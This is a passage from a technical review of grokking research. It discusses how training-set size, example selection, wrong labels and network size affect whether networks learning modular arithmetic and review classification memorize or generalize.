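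The bounds leave out constants, so they are more useful for predicting how the number of examples needed grows than for calculating it for one clock. The first row gives a minimum for low squared error. The second and third rows give numbers of examples that are sufficient under their assumptions, so a network might generalize from fewer.

Unlike these four results, a theorem by Gu and colleagues uses the parameter norm, which determines efficiency in Varma and colleagues' theory. They consider every network that fits the training pairs by a set margin with the smallest possible parameter norm. For modular addition, they prove that even the worst of these networks approaches perfect accuracy as the clock grows, for any fixed share of the table used in training, even 1%.

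So in their type of network, the critical dataset size, as a fraction of the table, must approach zero as the clock grows. The theorem gives no threshold for how large the clock has to be, so it provides no figure for 113 hours. It also describes the solutions with the smallest norm, which training may take a very long time to find, if it finds them at all.

### Learning from a network that has already generalized

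If training is the obstacle, helping a network find the rule should reduce the data it needs in practice. Singh and colleagues provided such help through distillation, in which a student network learns partly from the outputs of a teacher network. The student's loss is a weighted average of the usual cross-entropy on the correct answers and a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

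Singh and colleagues used a teacher that had grokked addition modulo 113 from 35% of the pairs to help a student learn addition modulo 107. The two tasks have the same answer only when a + b is less than 107, which is true of about half the student's pairs. To transfer what the tasks have in common, the researchers matched the two networks' outputs at the operator symbol rather than at the last symbol, where the network gives its answer. It is unclear what information the outputs at the operator symbol contain.

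Students distilled from the teacher generalized from 20% of the pairs on both addition and subtraction, whereas models trained the ordinary way had not generalized within 30,000 iterations. Singh and colleagues conclude that distillation makes grokking possible below the critical size.

That holds only for the threshold observed in their ordinary training. In arithmetic modulo 107, 20% of the pairs is about 2,290. Varma and colleagues' semi-grokking runs all used fewer pairs than that, and many of them eventually generalized perfectly.

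Tian's networks and Manir and Rupa's transformers also generalized from 20% of the table without a teacher, so Singh and colleagues may have stopped their ordinary runs too early.

Another experiment by Singh and colleagues came closer to the critical size as Varma and colleagues define it. They took the network that had grokked modulo 113 and continued training it on addition modulo 107, again with distillation. They report strong performance with 10% of the new pairs, or about 1,145. That is fewer than in any of Varma and colleagues' runs from scratch, and slightly more than the 800 to 1,000 pairs at which networks that had already generalized fell to about 70% accuracy.

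The starting weights may have helped as much as the teacher. Frequency 14 on the 113-hour clock advances by 0.124 of a turn per hour, and frequency 13 on the 107-hour clock by 0.121, so the network might have needed only to adjust its waves slightly instead of finding new ones.

A teacher can also provide information that the labels lack. On the seven-hour clock, the label for 3 + 5 gives only the answer, 1. A teacher that used a single frequency would score 1 highest, then 0 and 2 equally, then 3 and 6, and finally 4 and 5. A student could learn from this one example which hours are neighbours. The number of training pairs is therefore a poor measure of how much information a student receives. It is unknown whether the outputs in Singh and colleagues' experiment had this form.

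Such outputs could even lower the critical dataset size. To match the teacher by memorizing, the student would have to store a list of scores for each pair instead of one answer, which probably requires larger weights. The Fourier algorithm already produces such a list. If the efficiency account is right, a lookup table would then become less efficient than the rule at a smaller number of examples. The student might therefore generalize from a set that is below the critical size for ordinary training but above the critical size for training with a teacher.

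Giving the new network part of the solution also helps. Singh and colleagues mention embedding transfer, which speeds up grokking by copying a weaker network's learned embeddings into a stronger one. This fits the theory of Liu and colleagues, in which arranging the embeddings is the slow part of learning the rule.

An experiment could test whether a teacher changes which solution training favors or only helps the student find the rule. It would train a student with a teacher on about 500 pairs, well below Varma and colleagues' range for ungrokking to 70%, and then remove the teacher. If the efficiency account is right, a student that had generalized should slowly return to memorizing under weight decay.

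## Does it matter which examples are kept and whether their labels are right?

Two training sets of the same size can lead to different mechanisms. In one setup for modular addition, a random half of the table was enough for generalization, but a half that kept every pair (a, b) together with (b, a) was not, because it contained fewer distinct problems. A network can also store over a thousand wrong labels and still learn the rule, and with suitable weight decay it gives the true answers instead of the wrong labels.

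### Mirror images in the training set

A random split often puts (a,b) in the training set and its mirror image (b,a), which poses the same problem, in the test set. Tian and colleagues compared this with a symmetric split, which always keeps the two on the same side. They trained the same transformer on addition modulo 97, with half of the table (about 4,700 pairs) in the training set each time. With a random half, the network grokked. With a symmetric half, test accuracy stayed low for all 150,000 epochs, in ten runs with different seeds and splits. (They call this anti-grokking, the name Prakash and Martin use for a late loss of generalization.)

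A random half covers more distinct problems than a symmetric half with the same number of examples. It misses a problem only if both orders fall in the test set, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it covers about 75% of the problems. A symmetric half covers 50%. On this clock, that is about 3,540 distinct sums compared with 2,380.

If mirror images count as the same problem, a random 29% of the pairs covers half of the problems, since 1 − 0.71² ≈ 0.5. A symmetric half of the pairs also covers only half of the problems, so it is no more useful than a random 29% to a network that treats mirror images as the same. This network did not fully generalize even from a random 40%.

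Tian and colleagues also tried splits that kept only some mirror-image pairs together. If a share r of the pairs stay together, half of those are in the training set, while every separated pair has one member there. The coverage is then r/2 + (1 − r) = 1 − r/2.

| Training set | Number of pairs | Distinct problems covered | Grokked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric half | about 4,705 | 50% | no |
| Random 40% | 3,764 | 64% | no |
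| Half, with 70% of mirror images together | about 4,705 | 65% | no |
| Half, with 60% of mirror images together | about 4,705 | 70% | yes |
| Random 45% | 4,234 | 70% | yes |
| Random half | about 4,705 | 75% | yes |

A set of 4,234 pairs was enough, while some sets of 4,705 were not. In both series, the outcome changed between about 64% and 70% coverage. (Tian and colleagues give 68% for the split with 60% of mirror images together, but the formula, which agrees with their other values, gives 70%.) These intervals are too wide to prove that coverage alone decides the outcome, but coverage predicts it much better than the number of examples does.

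Part of the gap in test accuracy could come from the test pairs being easier when the training set is a random half. A lookup table that treats a + b and b + a as one entry would score about 50% on those pairs, but close to zero on the test pairs for a symmetric half.

This can't be the whole explanation, because test accuracy on the random half approached 99%, and a table would fail on the half of the test pairs whose mirror images are also in the test set. It also doesn't explain the intermediate splits. When the share of mirror images kept together falls from 70% to 60%, the share of test pairs that a table could get right rises only from about 30% to 40%, yet the network fails to grok at 70% and groks at 60%. A fairer comparison would score the random split only on test pairs whose mirror image is also in the test set.

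The efficiency account could explain the difference. If a table stores each problem once, it needs about a third fewer entries for the symmetric half than for the random half, so memorizing takes less norm, while the rule takes the same norm in both cases. However, these networks were trained without weight decay, so only an implicit bias toward small weights could have favoured the rule. Softmax Collapse could also explain the difference, since a network with fewer distinct problems to memorize may collapse sooner.

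A symmetric half probably contains enough information to learn the rule. Manir and Rupa's transformers, which used weight decay, generalized on the same clock from a random 20% of the table, which covers only about 36% of the distinct problems. A symmetric half would probably be enough for their networks, although nobody seems to have tried it.

The networks trained on symmetric halves also had some of the structure of the general circuit. A few frequencies stood out in the weights that connect neurons to answers, though much less clearly than in a network that had grokked. The general circuit may have started to form and then stalled, but these faint frequencies are not good evidence of that, because He and colleagues found a similar leaning towards single frequencies in a network that had only memorized.

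### One large table or two small ones

A fixed number of examples covers a larger share of a small table than of a large one. Ootani compared two ways of using 160 examples to learn ab + cd modulo 10. In the first, a single network trained on 160 of the 10,000 possible inputs, or 1.6%. In the second, one network trained on 80 multiplications and another on 80 additions, covering 80% of each 100-entry table. To answer a problem, the multiplication network computed the two products and the addition network added them.

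The specialists had an extra advantage because their training labels included the intermediate results. So Ootani trained a third version, a single network that saw the same 160 problems but had to write out both products before the final answer. Ootani ran each version ten times and again counted a run as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen problems.

| Version | Successes, weight decay 0.01 | Successes, weight decay 0.1 | Mean accuracy, weight decay 0.1 |
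|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, final answers only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 21% |
| Single network, with intermediate steps | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 31% |
| Two specialists | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 89% |

Only two of the ten successful runs had an adder that did as well on sums it had not seen as on those in its training set. In one of the other runs, the specialists solved 97% of the problems that ended in an addition from the training set but only 10% of the rest, which is what guessing would give. The adder had memorized its training examples, and the run still passed the 70% mark because the training set contained 80% of all additions. Ootani therefore describes the benefit as turning a problem of generalization into one of memorization.

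The multiplying network must have done better than that. If 97% of the final answers are right, nearly all of the products must be right too, even though its training set lacked a fifth of the multiplication table.

Ootani concludes from the third version that coverage matters, rather than the extra labels. This holds for the complete problems but not for the steps. A random set of 160 problems contains about 80 different combinations of the first two digits, so the single network with intermediate steps saw about as much of the multiplication table as the specialist. It still got both products right on only 31% of unseen problems.

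The training data for the model given all four digits didn't show which digits to ignore. Every product of a and b came with particular values of c and d, so the model could fit the answers by storing all four digits together. The specialist was trained without the irrelevant digits, c and d. The choice of examples can therefore matter even when two training sets contain the same facts.

### Leaving out a whole group

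A random sample leaves gaps throughout the table. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the gaps are concentrated in one kind of example. They used artificial data in which each class consists of several subclasses, each a cloud of points.

In their first dataset, each of the four classes had two subclasses, and all eight clouds were equally far apart. Networks trained without some of the subclasses stayed at a reduced test accuracy, which is unsurprising because the remaining clouds give no information about which class a missing one belongs to. When the researchers put back a few of the missing examples without changing the size of the training set, the networks generalized late. In one version, the rare subclasses were a fifth as large as the others, which for a training set of 2,000 would mean 84 examples of each rare subclass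 and 416 of each common one. They report that even 1% was enough, or about five examples against 495.

In the second dataset, each class had ten subclasses that lay close together. This time the networks generalized late even when some subclasses were missing completely from the training set, presumably because each missing subclass was close to others with the same label. As with the irregular Latin squares, what a network can infer about missing examples depends on how they relate to the training examples.

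Carvalho and colleagues conclude more broadly that a mismatch between the training and test distributions causes grokking. Their own results count against this, since small training sets with no imbalance also produced grokking. Grokking in modular addition also counts against it, because a random split gives both sets the same distribution. Carvalho and colleagues also multiplied all the starting weights by eight and used weak weight decay, a combination that delays generalization according to the theory of Lyu and colleagues. Because they measured only accuracy, their experiments do not show which mechanisms the networks used.

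### Using a few examples more often

Most grokking experiments use every training example thousands of times. When examples are plentiful, training can use new ones instead. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, found that moderate repetition can work much better than using only new examples. They trained transformers with 35 million parameters to multiply two whole numbers between 1 and 1,000,000 modulo 67. Every network processed 600 million examples in total, but the number of different examples varied.

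| Different examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy | Networks that reached 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Almost all new | about 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

A network that always answers 0 gets 3% accuracy. Networks trained on 10 million different examples or fewer overfitted, and those with 100 million or more learned almost nothing in the time available. With longer training, to 2 billion examples counting repeats, five of 19 networks with 100 million different examples reached 99% accuracy, but none of those that kept receiving new examples did.

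Repeating only part of the data also worked. When Charton and Kempe used 25 million examples 18 times each and another 150 million once, accuracy reached 92%. With 2.5 million examples used 60 times each and 450 million used once, it was 68%. Partial repetition helped only when repeated and single-use examples were mixed within the same batch.

Results in these experiments depended on how often examples were used, not on which ones were repeated. The repeated examples were selected at random, and choosing them more carefully brought no improvement. On a second task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, emphasizing examples with rare answers did not help. Replacing the repeated examples during training did not help either.

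These results do not carry over directly to grokking. Charton and Kempe point out that their networks generalized without a delay and trained on millions of examples. Their examples are also more redundant than those in the standard experiment. There are only 67² = 4,489 distinct multiplications modulo 67, so even 10 million examples contain each one over 2,000 times on average. The hard part is presumably learning which of the million possible inputs are equivalent, which the standard experiment avoids by using only numbers smaller than the modulus. Still, the results show that more distinct data is not always better when training time is limited.

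### Learning the rule from partly wrong answers

Changing a label keeps the same pairs in the training set but replaces an example of the rule with an exception. Doshi and colleagues took half of the table for addition modulo 97, about 4,700 pairs, as a training set and gave random labels to 35% of it, about 1,650 pairs. Without weight decay, a network with 500 neurons fitted nearly all the labels, both right and wrong, and still answered nearly all test pairs correctly.

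On a training pair with a wrong label, the true answer and the wrong one from the training data both had clearly larger logits than any other answer. The network gave whichever of the two had the larger logit. Without weight decay, this was the wrong answer. As weight decay increased, the wrong answer's logit shrank until the true answer's was larger.

Doshi and colleagues distinguish several regimes, including inversion, in which test accuracy is higher than training accuracy. This happens when a network gives the correct answer for training pairs whose labels are wrong.

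| Regime | Fits correct training labels | Fits wrong training labels | Generalizes | Typical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | yes | yes | yes | no weight decay |
| Partial inversion | yes | some | yes | weight decay of 5 |
| Full inversion | yes | no | yes | weight decay of 15 |
| Forgetting | no | no | not at the end | weight decay of 20 |
| Memorization | yes | yes | no | too little data or too many wrong labels |

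The weight decay values apply to the network described above. In the full inversion regime, training accuracy ended near 65%, the share of labels the researchers had left unchanged. The network first grokked, with high accuracy on both the training labels and the test pairs, and later lost the wrong labels it had memorized. In the forgetting regime, test accuracy also rose to 100%, but then the weights shrank towards zero and the network lost all accuracy.

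Removing neurons had a similar effect to weight decay. When Doshi and colleagues pruned the least wave-like neurons, accuracy on the training labels fell to about 65%, because the network now followed the rule instead of the wrong labels. In a network with partial inversion, pruning the most wave-like neurons made it fit more of the wrong labels. This is strong evidence that the two mechanisms were active at the same time and competed to determine the same logits.

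Dropout and batch normalization had the same effect. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, left fewer memorizing neurons, as weight decay did. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, kept the memorizing neurons but reduced their influence.

The efficiency account suggests why weight decay removes memorized wrong labels first. If the rule gives the true answer a logit of 10, a lookup table needs to add nothing for a correctly labelled pair, but for a wrongly labelled one it must raise the wrong answer's logit above 10. Each wrong label therefore needs its own large contribution, while the correct labels all share the same rule. Varma and colleagues' theory does not strictly cover this case, because it assumes that both circuits fit the whole training set.

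With a larger training set, networks generalized despite a larger share of wrong labels, and with weight decay they generalized from fewer examples. Doshi and colleagues used squared error for their main results. But with cross-entropy, the network was much more sensitive to wrong labels, and inversion occurred only in a narrow range of weight decay.

### How wrong labels weaken the general circuit

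Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy and found a similar sequence, except when they used no weight decay. They trained a two-layer network on 80% of the table for addition modulo 113, with random labels for 10% of the training pairs. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the network fitted all the labels and generalized. At 0.0005, it generalized but no longer fitted the wrong labels, and at 0.001 training failed. Without weight decay, it fitted every label but got almost no test pairs right, whereas Doshi and colleagues' network generalized. The different loss functions are a likely reason, since Softmax Collapse affects only networks trained with cross-entropy.

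The theory in the same paper describes how wrong labels affect the growth of waves. If q is the share of wrong labels and λ is the strength of weight decay, then early in training, while the weights are small,

change in weights ≈ (1 − q) × (change from a fully correct table) − λ × (weights) + random error.

The random error averages out to zero, and its variance shrinks as the clock and the training set grow. Wrong labels therefore weaken the push towards the right rule without pushing the network towards a different one. The push falls to 90% of its strength when 10% of the labels are wrong and to 20% when 80% are. Weight decay stays as strong as before, so an amount that is harmless with clean data could stop the waves from growing when many labels are wrong.

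Wang and colleagues tested part of this by measuring which training pairs made each neuron grow. The neurons that came to hold clean waves grew almost entirely because of correctly labelled pairs. This is some of the most direct evidence of how data lead to a mechanism, because it traces the growth of the generalizing circuit to particular examples within a single run.

### Why networks fit the wrong labels first

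Liu and Lu found that when networks were trained on modular addition with some wrong labels, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with several optimizers and network sizes, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

Wang and colleagues explain this by counting the training pairs that share both a number and a label. On the seven-hour clock, 3 + 5 = 1. No other sum that starts with 3 or ends with 5 gives 1, so associating either number with the answer 1 doesn't help the network fit any other correct example. If 3 + 5 is wrongly labeled 4, it shares a number and a label with two correct examples, 3 + 1 = 4 and 6 + 5 = 4. Associating either 3 or 5 with the answer 4 then helps the network fit two examples at once.

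In a complete table for a large clock, a wrongly labelled pair has about two such partners on average, and a correctly labelled pair has about 2q, where q is the fraction of wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a correctly labelled pair has about 0.2. This difference explains why the wrong labels lead early and why the gap is larger when there are fewer of them. The associations are useless for learning the rule, so they help only at the start.

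Liu and Lu suggest that the effect is more general and also occurs with handwritten digits. After one epoch with 5% wrong labels, their network fitted 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the correct ones. But these numbers are not evidence of memorization, because chance could produce nearly the same result. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, a network that has memorized nothing and is right 2.86% of the time will match (100 − 2.86)/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance. After the second epoch, the same calculation gives 6.0%, close to the 6.47% they measured. The finding that networks fit wrong labels first is therefore well supported only for modular arithmetic.

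Stopping training early, a common way to limit the damage from wrong labels, would fail in modular arithmetic. The method relies on stopping before the network has memorized the wrong labels, but here the network memorizes them within the first few hundred epochs and learns the rule much later.

### How much of the rule survives

When most labels are wrong, a network's weights may contain the rule even if its answers don't reflect it. Liu and Lu recovered the rule from networks trained on half of the table for addition modulo 113, with 80% of the labels wrong. The training set had about 1,280 correct answers, or 10% of the full table, and 5,110 wrong ones. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalize from 10% of the table in 40,000 epochs, even with no wrong labels, though Liu and Lu trained for 200,000.

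Whether these networks had learned the rule is debatable, because the filter that recovered it relies on knowing what the solution looks like. The filter keeps only the strongest wave in each neuron. It also raised test accuracy in networks trained on entirely correct labels, so it may complete a partly formed circuit as well as reveal a finished one.

Two other results suggest that much of the circuit was already there. For the waves to compute a sum, the starting point of each neuron's output wave must equal the sum of the starting points of its two input waves. The trained weights roughly satisfied this relation, which the filter does not enforce, though less accurately when more labels were wrong. When the researchers changed the activation function after training, without adjusting any weights, test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while the networks fitted fewer of the wrong labels.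 The stored answers, unlike the rule, therefore depended on the exact shape of the activation function.

The result was similar but weaker in a transformer. When Liu and Lu kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer, the share of wrong labels it fitted dropped from 100% to 37%, and test accuracy rose from 77% to 88%.

The architecture can also prevent a network from storing wrong labels. Liu and Lu trained networks that, like the one He and colleagues studied, give the same output for (a,b) and (b,a). When the two orders had different random labels, the networks could not fit every wrong label because they could not fit both orders. When both orders had the same wrong label, large enough networks fitted them all. With stronger weight decay, the networks did not fit the contradictory labels and generalized well. As in the symmetric split, an example's effect depends on whether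 its mirror image is also in the training set, and here it also depends on whether the two labels agree.

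## How does the size of the network change the data it needs?

In modular arithmetic, larger networks have generalized from fewer examples than smaller ones. They are also more likely to memorize the training set first and generalize only after a delay, because they can store more answers and do so faster.

### How much a network can memorize

A network's memorization capacity is the amount of arbitrary information it can store. Huang and colleagues measured it by giving random labels to all 12,769 pairs of the 113-hour clock. They trained one-layer transformers of different widths on the whole table and counted the labels each one fitted. The pairs (a,b) and (b,a) always had the same label, as they do in real addition, so there were only 6,441 independent labels. Capacity rose with width and hardly varied between seeds. Once a network fits the whole table, however, the test can't show how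 much more it could store.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured capacity in bits. They trained two-layer transformers on random labels and calculated how much better each network predicted the labels than uniform guessing would. Their vocabulary for modulus 113 has 115 symbols (the numbers, an operation sign and an equals sign), so a random label carries log₂115 ≈ 6.85 bits. A network that gives the right label a probability of 1 has stored all 6.85 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1/2 has stored 5.85. Capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter. Song and Ye measured this in networks with at most 21,000 parameters and extrapolated it to much larger ones.

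Their main task is division, trained on half of the table. For modulus 113 there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 pairs, since division by zero is excluded, and half of them is 6,328. Storing the answers takes

6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits,

which requires about 43,300 / 0.785 ≈ 55,000 parameters. Some networks slightly smaller than this still reached nearly perfect accuracy on both training and test pairs, so the rule must take up less room than the table.

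### One training set, several outcomes

In Huang and colleagues' experiments on addition, wider networks had more capacity and needed less data to generalize. A network of width 32 needed about 4,000 pairs for nearly perfect test accuracy, compared with 3,000 at width 64. Huang and colleagues call these numbers critical dataset sizes, although they are observed thresholds. Together, the two trends give four regimes.

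| Regime | Size of the training set | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | more than the network can memorize | width 8, 3,000 pairs | memorizes a part, then partly generalizes |
| Memorization only | below the threshold | width 32, 2,600 pairs | fits the training set, test accuracy near zero |
| Semi-grokking | near the threshold | width 32, 3,000 pairs | middling test accuracy after a delay |
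| Grokking | above the threshold but within capacity | width 64, 3,000 pairs | nearly perfect test accuracy after a delay |

The same number of pairs thus led to three different outcomes at three widths.

In progression, the network learns the general rule in a different way. It cannot store its whole training set, so at some point it can lower its loss further only by learning the rule. Training and test accuracy then rise together, and the parameter norm usually rises too, whereas it falls in grokking. The examples that the network still gets wrong push it toward the rule, so the circuit for the rule need not be the more efficient one. The effect varied between seeds, and some runs hardly showed it.

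When data are scarce, enlarging a network can make it generalize worse. With 2,600 training pairs, average test accuracy first rose with width, fell to zero at widths of 24 to 40, and then rose again. Researchers call this pattern double descent, because the test error falls twice. With 3,000 pairs, accuracy only dipped, and with 4,000 or more, it rose without a dip. With a harder rule, (a + b)², the fall to zero also occurred at 3,000 pairs.

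Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, had already found a similar pattern for division modulo 97. They trained transformers of different widths for 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss fell, rose sharply around the width at which the network could fit its training set, and fell again. They call this model-wise grokking because generalization appears at widths well beyond the one needed for perfect training accuracy, just as it normally appears many training steps after the network reaches that accuracy.

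### How fast a network memorizes and generalizes

A network with enough capacity to memorize its training set may still learn the rule first. Song and Ye therefore measured two timescales separately:

- The memorization time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random labels, with as many examples as in the real training set.
- The generalization time is the number of epochs it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on the real task.

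The experiments used ten prime moduli from 97 to 139 and ten seeds per network size. The networks trained in batches of 512 examples, so one epoch at modulus 113 contains 13 updates, compared with one in Nanda and colleagues' experiments.

The memorization time depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the labels fill:

memorization time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f).

A network with 200,000 parameters can store about 157,000 bits. The 43,300 bits for modulus 113 fill 27.6% of that, so the formula gives 259 epochs. In a network twice as large, they fill 13.8%, and the formula gives 56 epochs. Doubling the size again lowers the result only to 26 epochs, and further increases cannot lower it below 12.

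Song and Ye suggest that memorization slows down as a network fills up because the examples interfere with each other. They all share the same weights, so an update that corrects one answer can spoil others. Suppose each stored example blocks c of the P directions in which the weights can move. After n examples, the share of an update that survives, measured by its squared length, is on average

(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P).

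If c is 114, one less than the number of symbols, 2.7% of the update survives in the network with 200,000 parameters and 16% survives in the network twice that size. Memorization should then be about six times as fast in the larger network, which is not far from the factor of 4.6 in the fitted formula. But Song and Ye made this comparison after seeing the data, and they did not measure how many directions an example actually blocks.

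The generalization time also falls as networks grow, but at first less steeply than the memorization time. It is roughly proportional to P^(−1.11), so doubling the number of parameters cuts it by slightly more than half. Small networks learn the rule faster than they could memorize the table, but above some size memorization is faster.

Across the ten moduli, the network size at which all ten seeds first showed a delay closely followed this crossing point, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The delay began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing point predicted. The crossing point predicted the onset better than the modulus or the capacity alone did.

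However, Song and Ye count any delay as grokking, even one epoch, if it occurs in all ten seeds. At modulus 113, networks with 138,000 parameters met this standard with a shortest delay of only two epochs. According to the fitted formula, such a network takes about 190 epochs to generalize. A two-epoch delay can easily occur without a separate lookup table, since a network that is still learning a rule may do slightly better on the examples it trains on.

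The crossing point also depends on how accuracy is measured. Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout on, which makes a network look worse, but test accuracy with dropout off. Scoring the random-label runs without dropout shortened the measured memorization time by a factor of two to fourteen, most in narrow networks. That would move the crossing to smaller networks. Some networks with no measured delay may also have memorized first.

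Some evidence suggests that the relation holds more widely. The crossing and the onset stayed closely linked when Song and Ye varied the training fraction, but the link was weaker when they varied weight decay. The gap between the two points changed with the settings, so predicting the exact onset from the crossing requires recalibration in each new set-up. For networks of different depths, they could locate both points in only two of 25 cases.

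### When there is no delay

A network that shows no grokking may have failed to generalize, or it may have learned the rule straight away. Song and Ye found immediate learning both in small networks and with large moduli.

Small networks can have enough parameters to store the table but too little time to do so before they generalize. Two networks with about 114,000 parameters, twice the estimated minimum for modulus 113, took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to memorize random labels. (The fitted formula gives only about 2,700, partly because the fit excluded runs that had not finished after 5,000 epochs.) Two networks with 99,000 parameters had still not memorized them after 30,000 epochs. A network with 114,000 parameters should generalize in only about 230 epochs, long before it could memorize the answers.

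With a larger modulus, there is more to memorize. Half of the division table for modulus 197 has 19,306 examples and about 147,000 bits of labels, 3.4 times as many bits as for modulus 113. A network has to be larger to memorize these labels quickly, but a larger network also learns the rule sooner. Song and Ye extrapolated both times, using a version of the memorization formula fitted mainly to smaller networks. They predict that a network with two million parameters at modulus 197 would take about 13 epochs to memorize and 8 to generalize. Beyond a modulus of about 168, the extrapolated curves of memorization and generalization time against network size no longer cross, so no size of network should grok consistently. This threshold is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193.

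The experiments roughly agreed with the predicted limit. At moduli 193, 197 and 199, no tested size showed a delay in all ten seeds. At 173, 181 and 191, which also lie beyond the limit, five sizes in total still did. Individual runs could be delayed even at the largest moduli. In one group of networks at modulus 197, eight of the ten seeds showed a delay of one or two epochs.

In the main set of 180 runs at modulus 197, all but three networks reached the training threshold, the test threshold, or both. Most of these generalized without delay because they had enough data to learn the rule before they could memorize the examples.

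Removing data brought the delay back. The table shows the smallest network sizes at modulus 197 for which every seed showed the delay, this time with five seeds per size.

| Training fraction | Training examples | Parameters at which consistent delay began |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19,306 | at no tested size (ten seeds) |
| 40% | about 15,400 | about 760,000 |
| 30% | about 11,600 | about 210,000 |
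| 25% | about 9,700 | about 110,000 |

With less data, smaller networks memorized before they generalized. The task and the training method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the delay between memorizing and generalizing depends on the amount of data relative to network size.

Tian and colleagues found a similar trend with a different task. They kept the network fixed and trained it on x^y modulo 1997, with x and y running from 0 up to a limit that they raised from 96 to 1,996. At each limit they tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. As the dataset grew, the combinations that led only to memorization disappeared, and more of them made training and test accuracy rise together. No combination produced grokking, and with the largest datasets the network could not fit the training set under many of them.

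They explain this by how examples constrain the weights. Each new example rules out some weight settings that fit the training set but not the test set, until nearly every setting that fits the training set also fits the test set. They see grokking as a sign that the training set is too small for the network, rather than a sign of a hidden ability.

### Do larger networks need more data or less?

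Huang and colleagues' larger networks needed less data, but Zhu, Fu and colleagues report the opposite in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024). They trained small transformers with widths from 16 to 256 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using between 10% and 100% of about 21,000 reviews. The wider the network, the more reviews it needed to reach 80% test accuracy. Networks with more layers also needed more data.

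The training method may explain why wider networks seemed to need more data. To produce grokking, Zhu and colleagues multiplied all the starting weights by ten and used weak weight decay, a combination that delays generalization. Wider networks have more weights and usually start with a larger norm, so they may have needed more training time rather than more data. Zhu and colleagues note that larger language models normally need less data to reach the same performance, and suspect that their set-up is unusually hard for large networks.

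Kataria found that doubling a network's width cut the time to generalize in modular arithmetic by only about 17%. Zhu and colleagues studied how much data a network needed to reach a given accuracy, so the two results don't conflict. Width could change the amount of data needed considerably but have little effect on the time to generalize when data are plentiful, as they were in most of Kataria's runs.

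Kataria's result is harder to reconcile with Song and Ye's, since both concern the time to generalize in modular arithmetic. Doubling the width of Song and Ye's transformers roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so by their formula generalization should be about four times faster. But they fitted the formula mainly to small networks, with fewer than about 250,000 parameters at modulus 113, while Kataria's networks had between 100,000 and 960,000. When Song and Ye compared single runs at widths from 64 to 512, the time to generalize fell only as width^(−0.12), an even weaker effect than Kataria's width^(−0.27).

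Width therefore seems to matter most when a network is barely large enough for the task. This would also fit Huang and colleagues' results, in which the threshold fell from 4,000 to 3,000 pairs as the width rose from 32 to 64. This may be because narrow networks implement the rule less well. In Gromov's formula for a network that adds with waves, the unwanted terms cancel more accurately with more neurons. If a narrow network needs larger weights to compensate, its general circuit is less efficient and its critical dataset size is higher. Huang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their experiments cannot confirm this.

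Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of size. Manir and Rupa found that four-layer networks without attention failed to generalize, whereas eight-layer networks grokked if they had residual connections, which let signals skip layers. The deeper networks succeeded because these connections made them easier to train, so size alone cannot explain the result.

The size a network needs also depends on what else it has to learn. Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition examples with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction examples that had random labels, so a network could only memorize them. To generalize well on addition, a network trained on this mixture had to be about 1,570 times as large as one trained on addition alone. They suggest that only a very large network has enough spare capacity to learn the addition rule while memorizing the subtraction examples. However, doubling the number of random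 examples hardly changed the size required, which is surprising if capacity is the main limit. Giving the two tasks separate parameters reduced the size needed, so interference between the tasks probably matters too.

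## Do the same controls work in language tasks?

The amount of training data also affects generalization in language tasks, but less abruptly than in modular addition. When a network has to combine facts, generalization also depends on which facts appear together in the training examples. Most of the evidence is about test accuracy, and only a few studies have looked for the mechanism behind it.

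### Removing reviews at random

Zhu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random subsets of four datasets: modular addition, IMDB film reviews, Yelp business reviews, and a set of instructions for classifying biomedical questions. They describe three regimes, which are clearest for addition modulo 113. The networks always memorized their training pairs within about 500 steps.

| Regime | Test accuracy during training | Example in modular addition |
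|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | stays low after memorization | below 50% with 1,000 or 1,500 pairs |
| Sufficiency | rises long after memorization | 100% after about 3,500 steps with 2,000 pairs |
| Surplus | rises together with training accuracy | 100% after about 500 steps with much larger sets |

The time to generalize is longest at the threshold and falls to the memorization time as the number of examples increases. Zhu and colleagues call this threshold the critical data size and define it by the test accuracy a network reaches, so it is an observed threshold. It is surprisingly low, given that Nanda and colleagues' very similar networks had not generalized from 2,550 pairs after 40,000 epochs. The reason for the difference is unclear.

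Models trained on the review datasets did not grok under normal conditions, so Zhu and colleagues used the tenfold larger starting weights and a weight decay of only 0.01, compared with 1 for addition. In one run on film reviews, test accuracy then stayed near chance (50%) for about 350,000 steps before jumping to about 87%.

Much of this delay probably comes from the large starting weights. At the learning rate of 0.001, weight decay removes 0.001% of each weight per step, so undoing a tenfold increase takes about 230,000 steps. The large starting weights would also explain why more data did not remove the delay. Above the threshold, the time to generalize stayed at around 400,000 steps, so the surplus regime never appeared with the film reviews.

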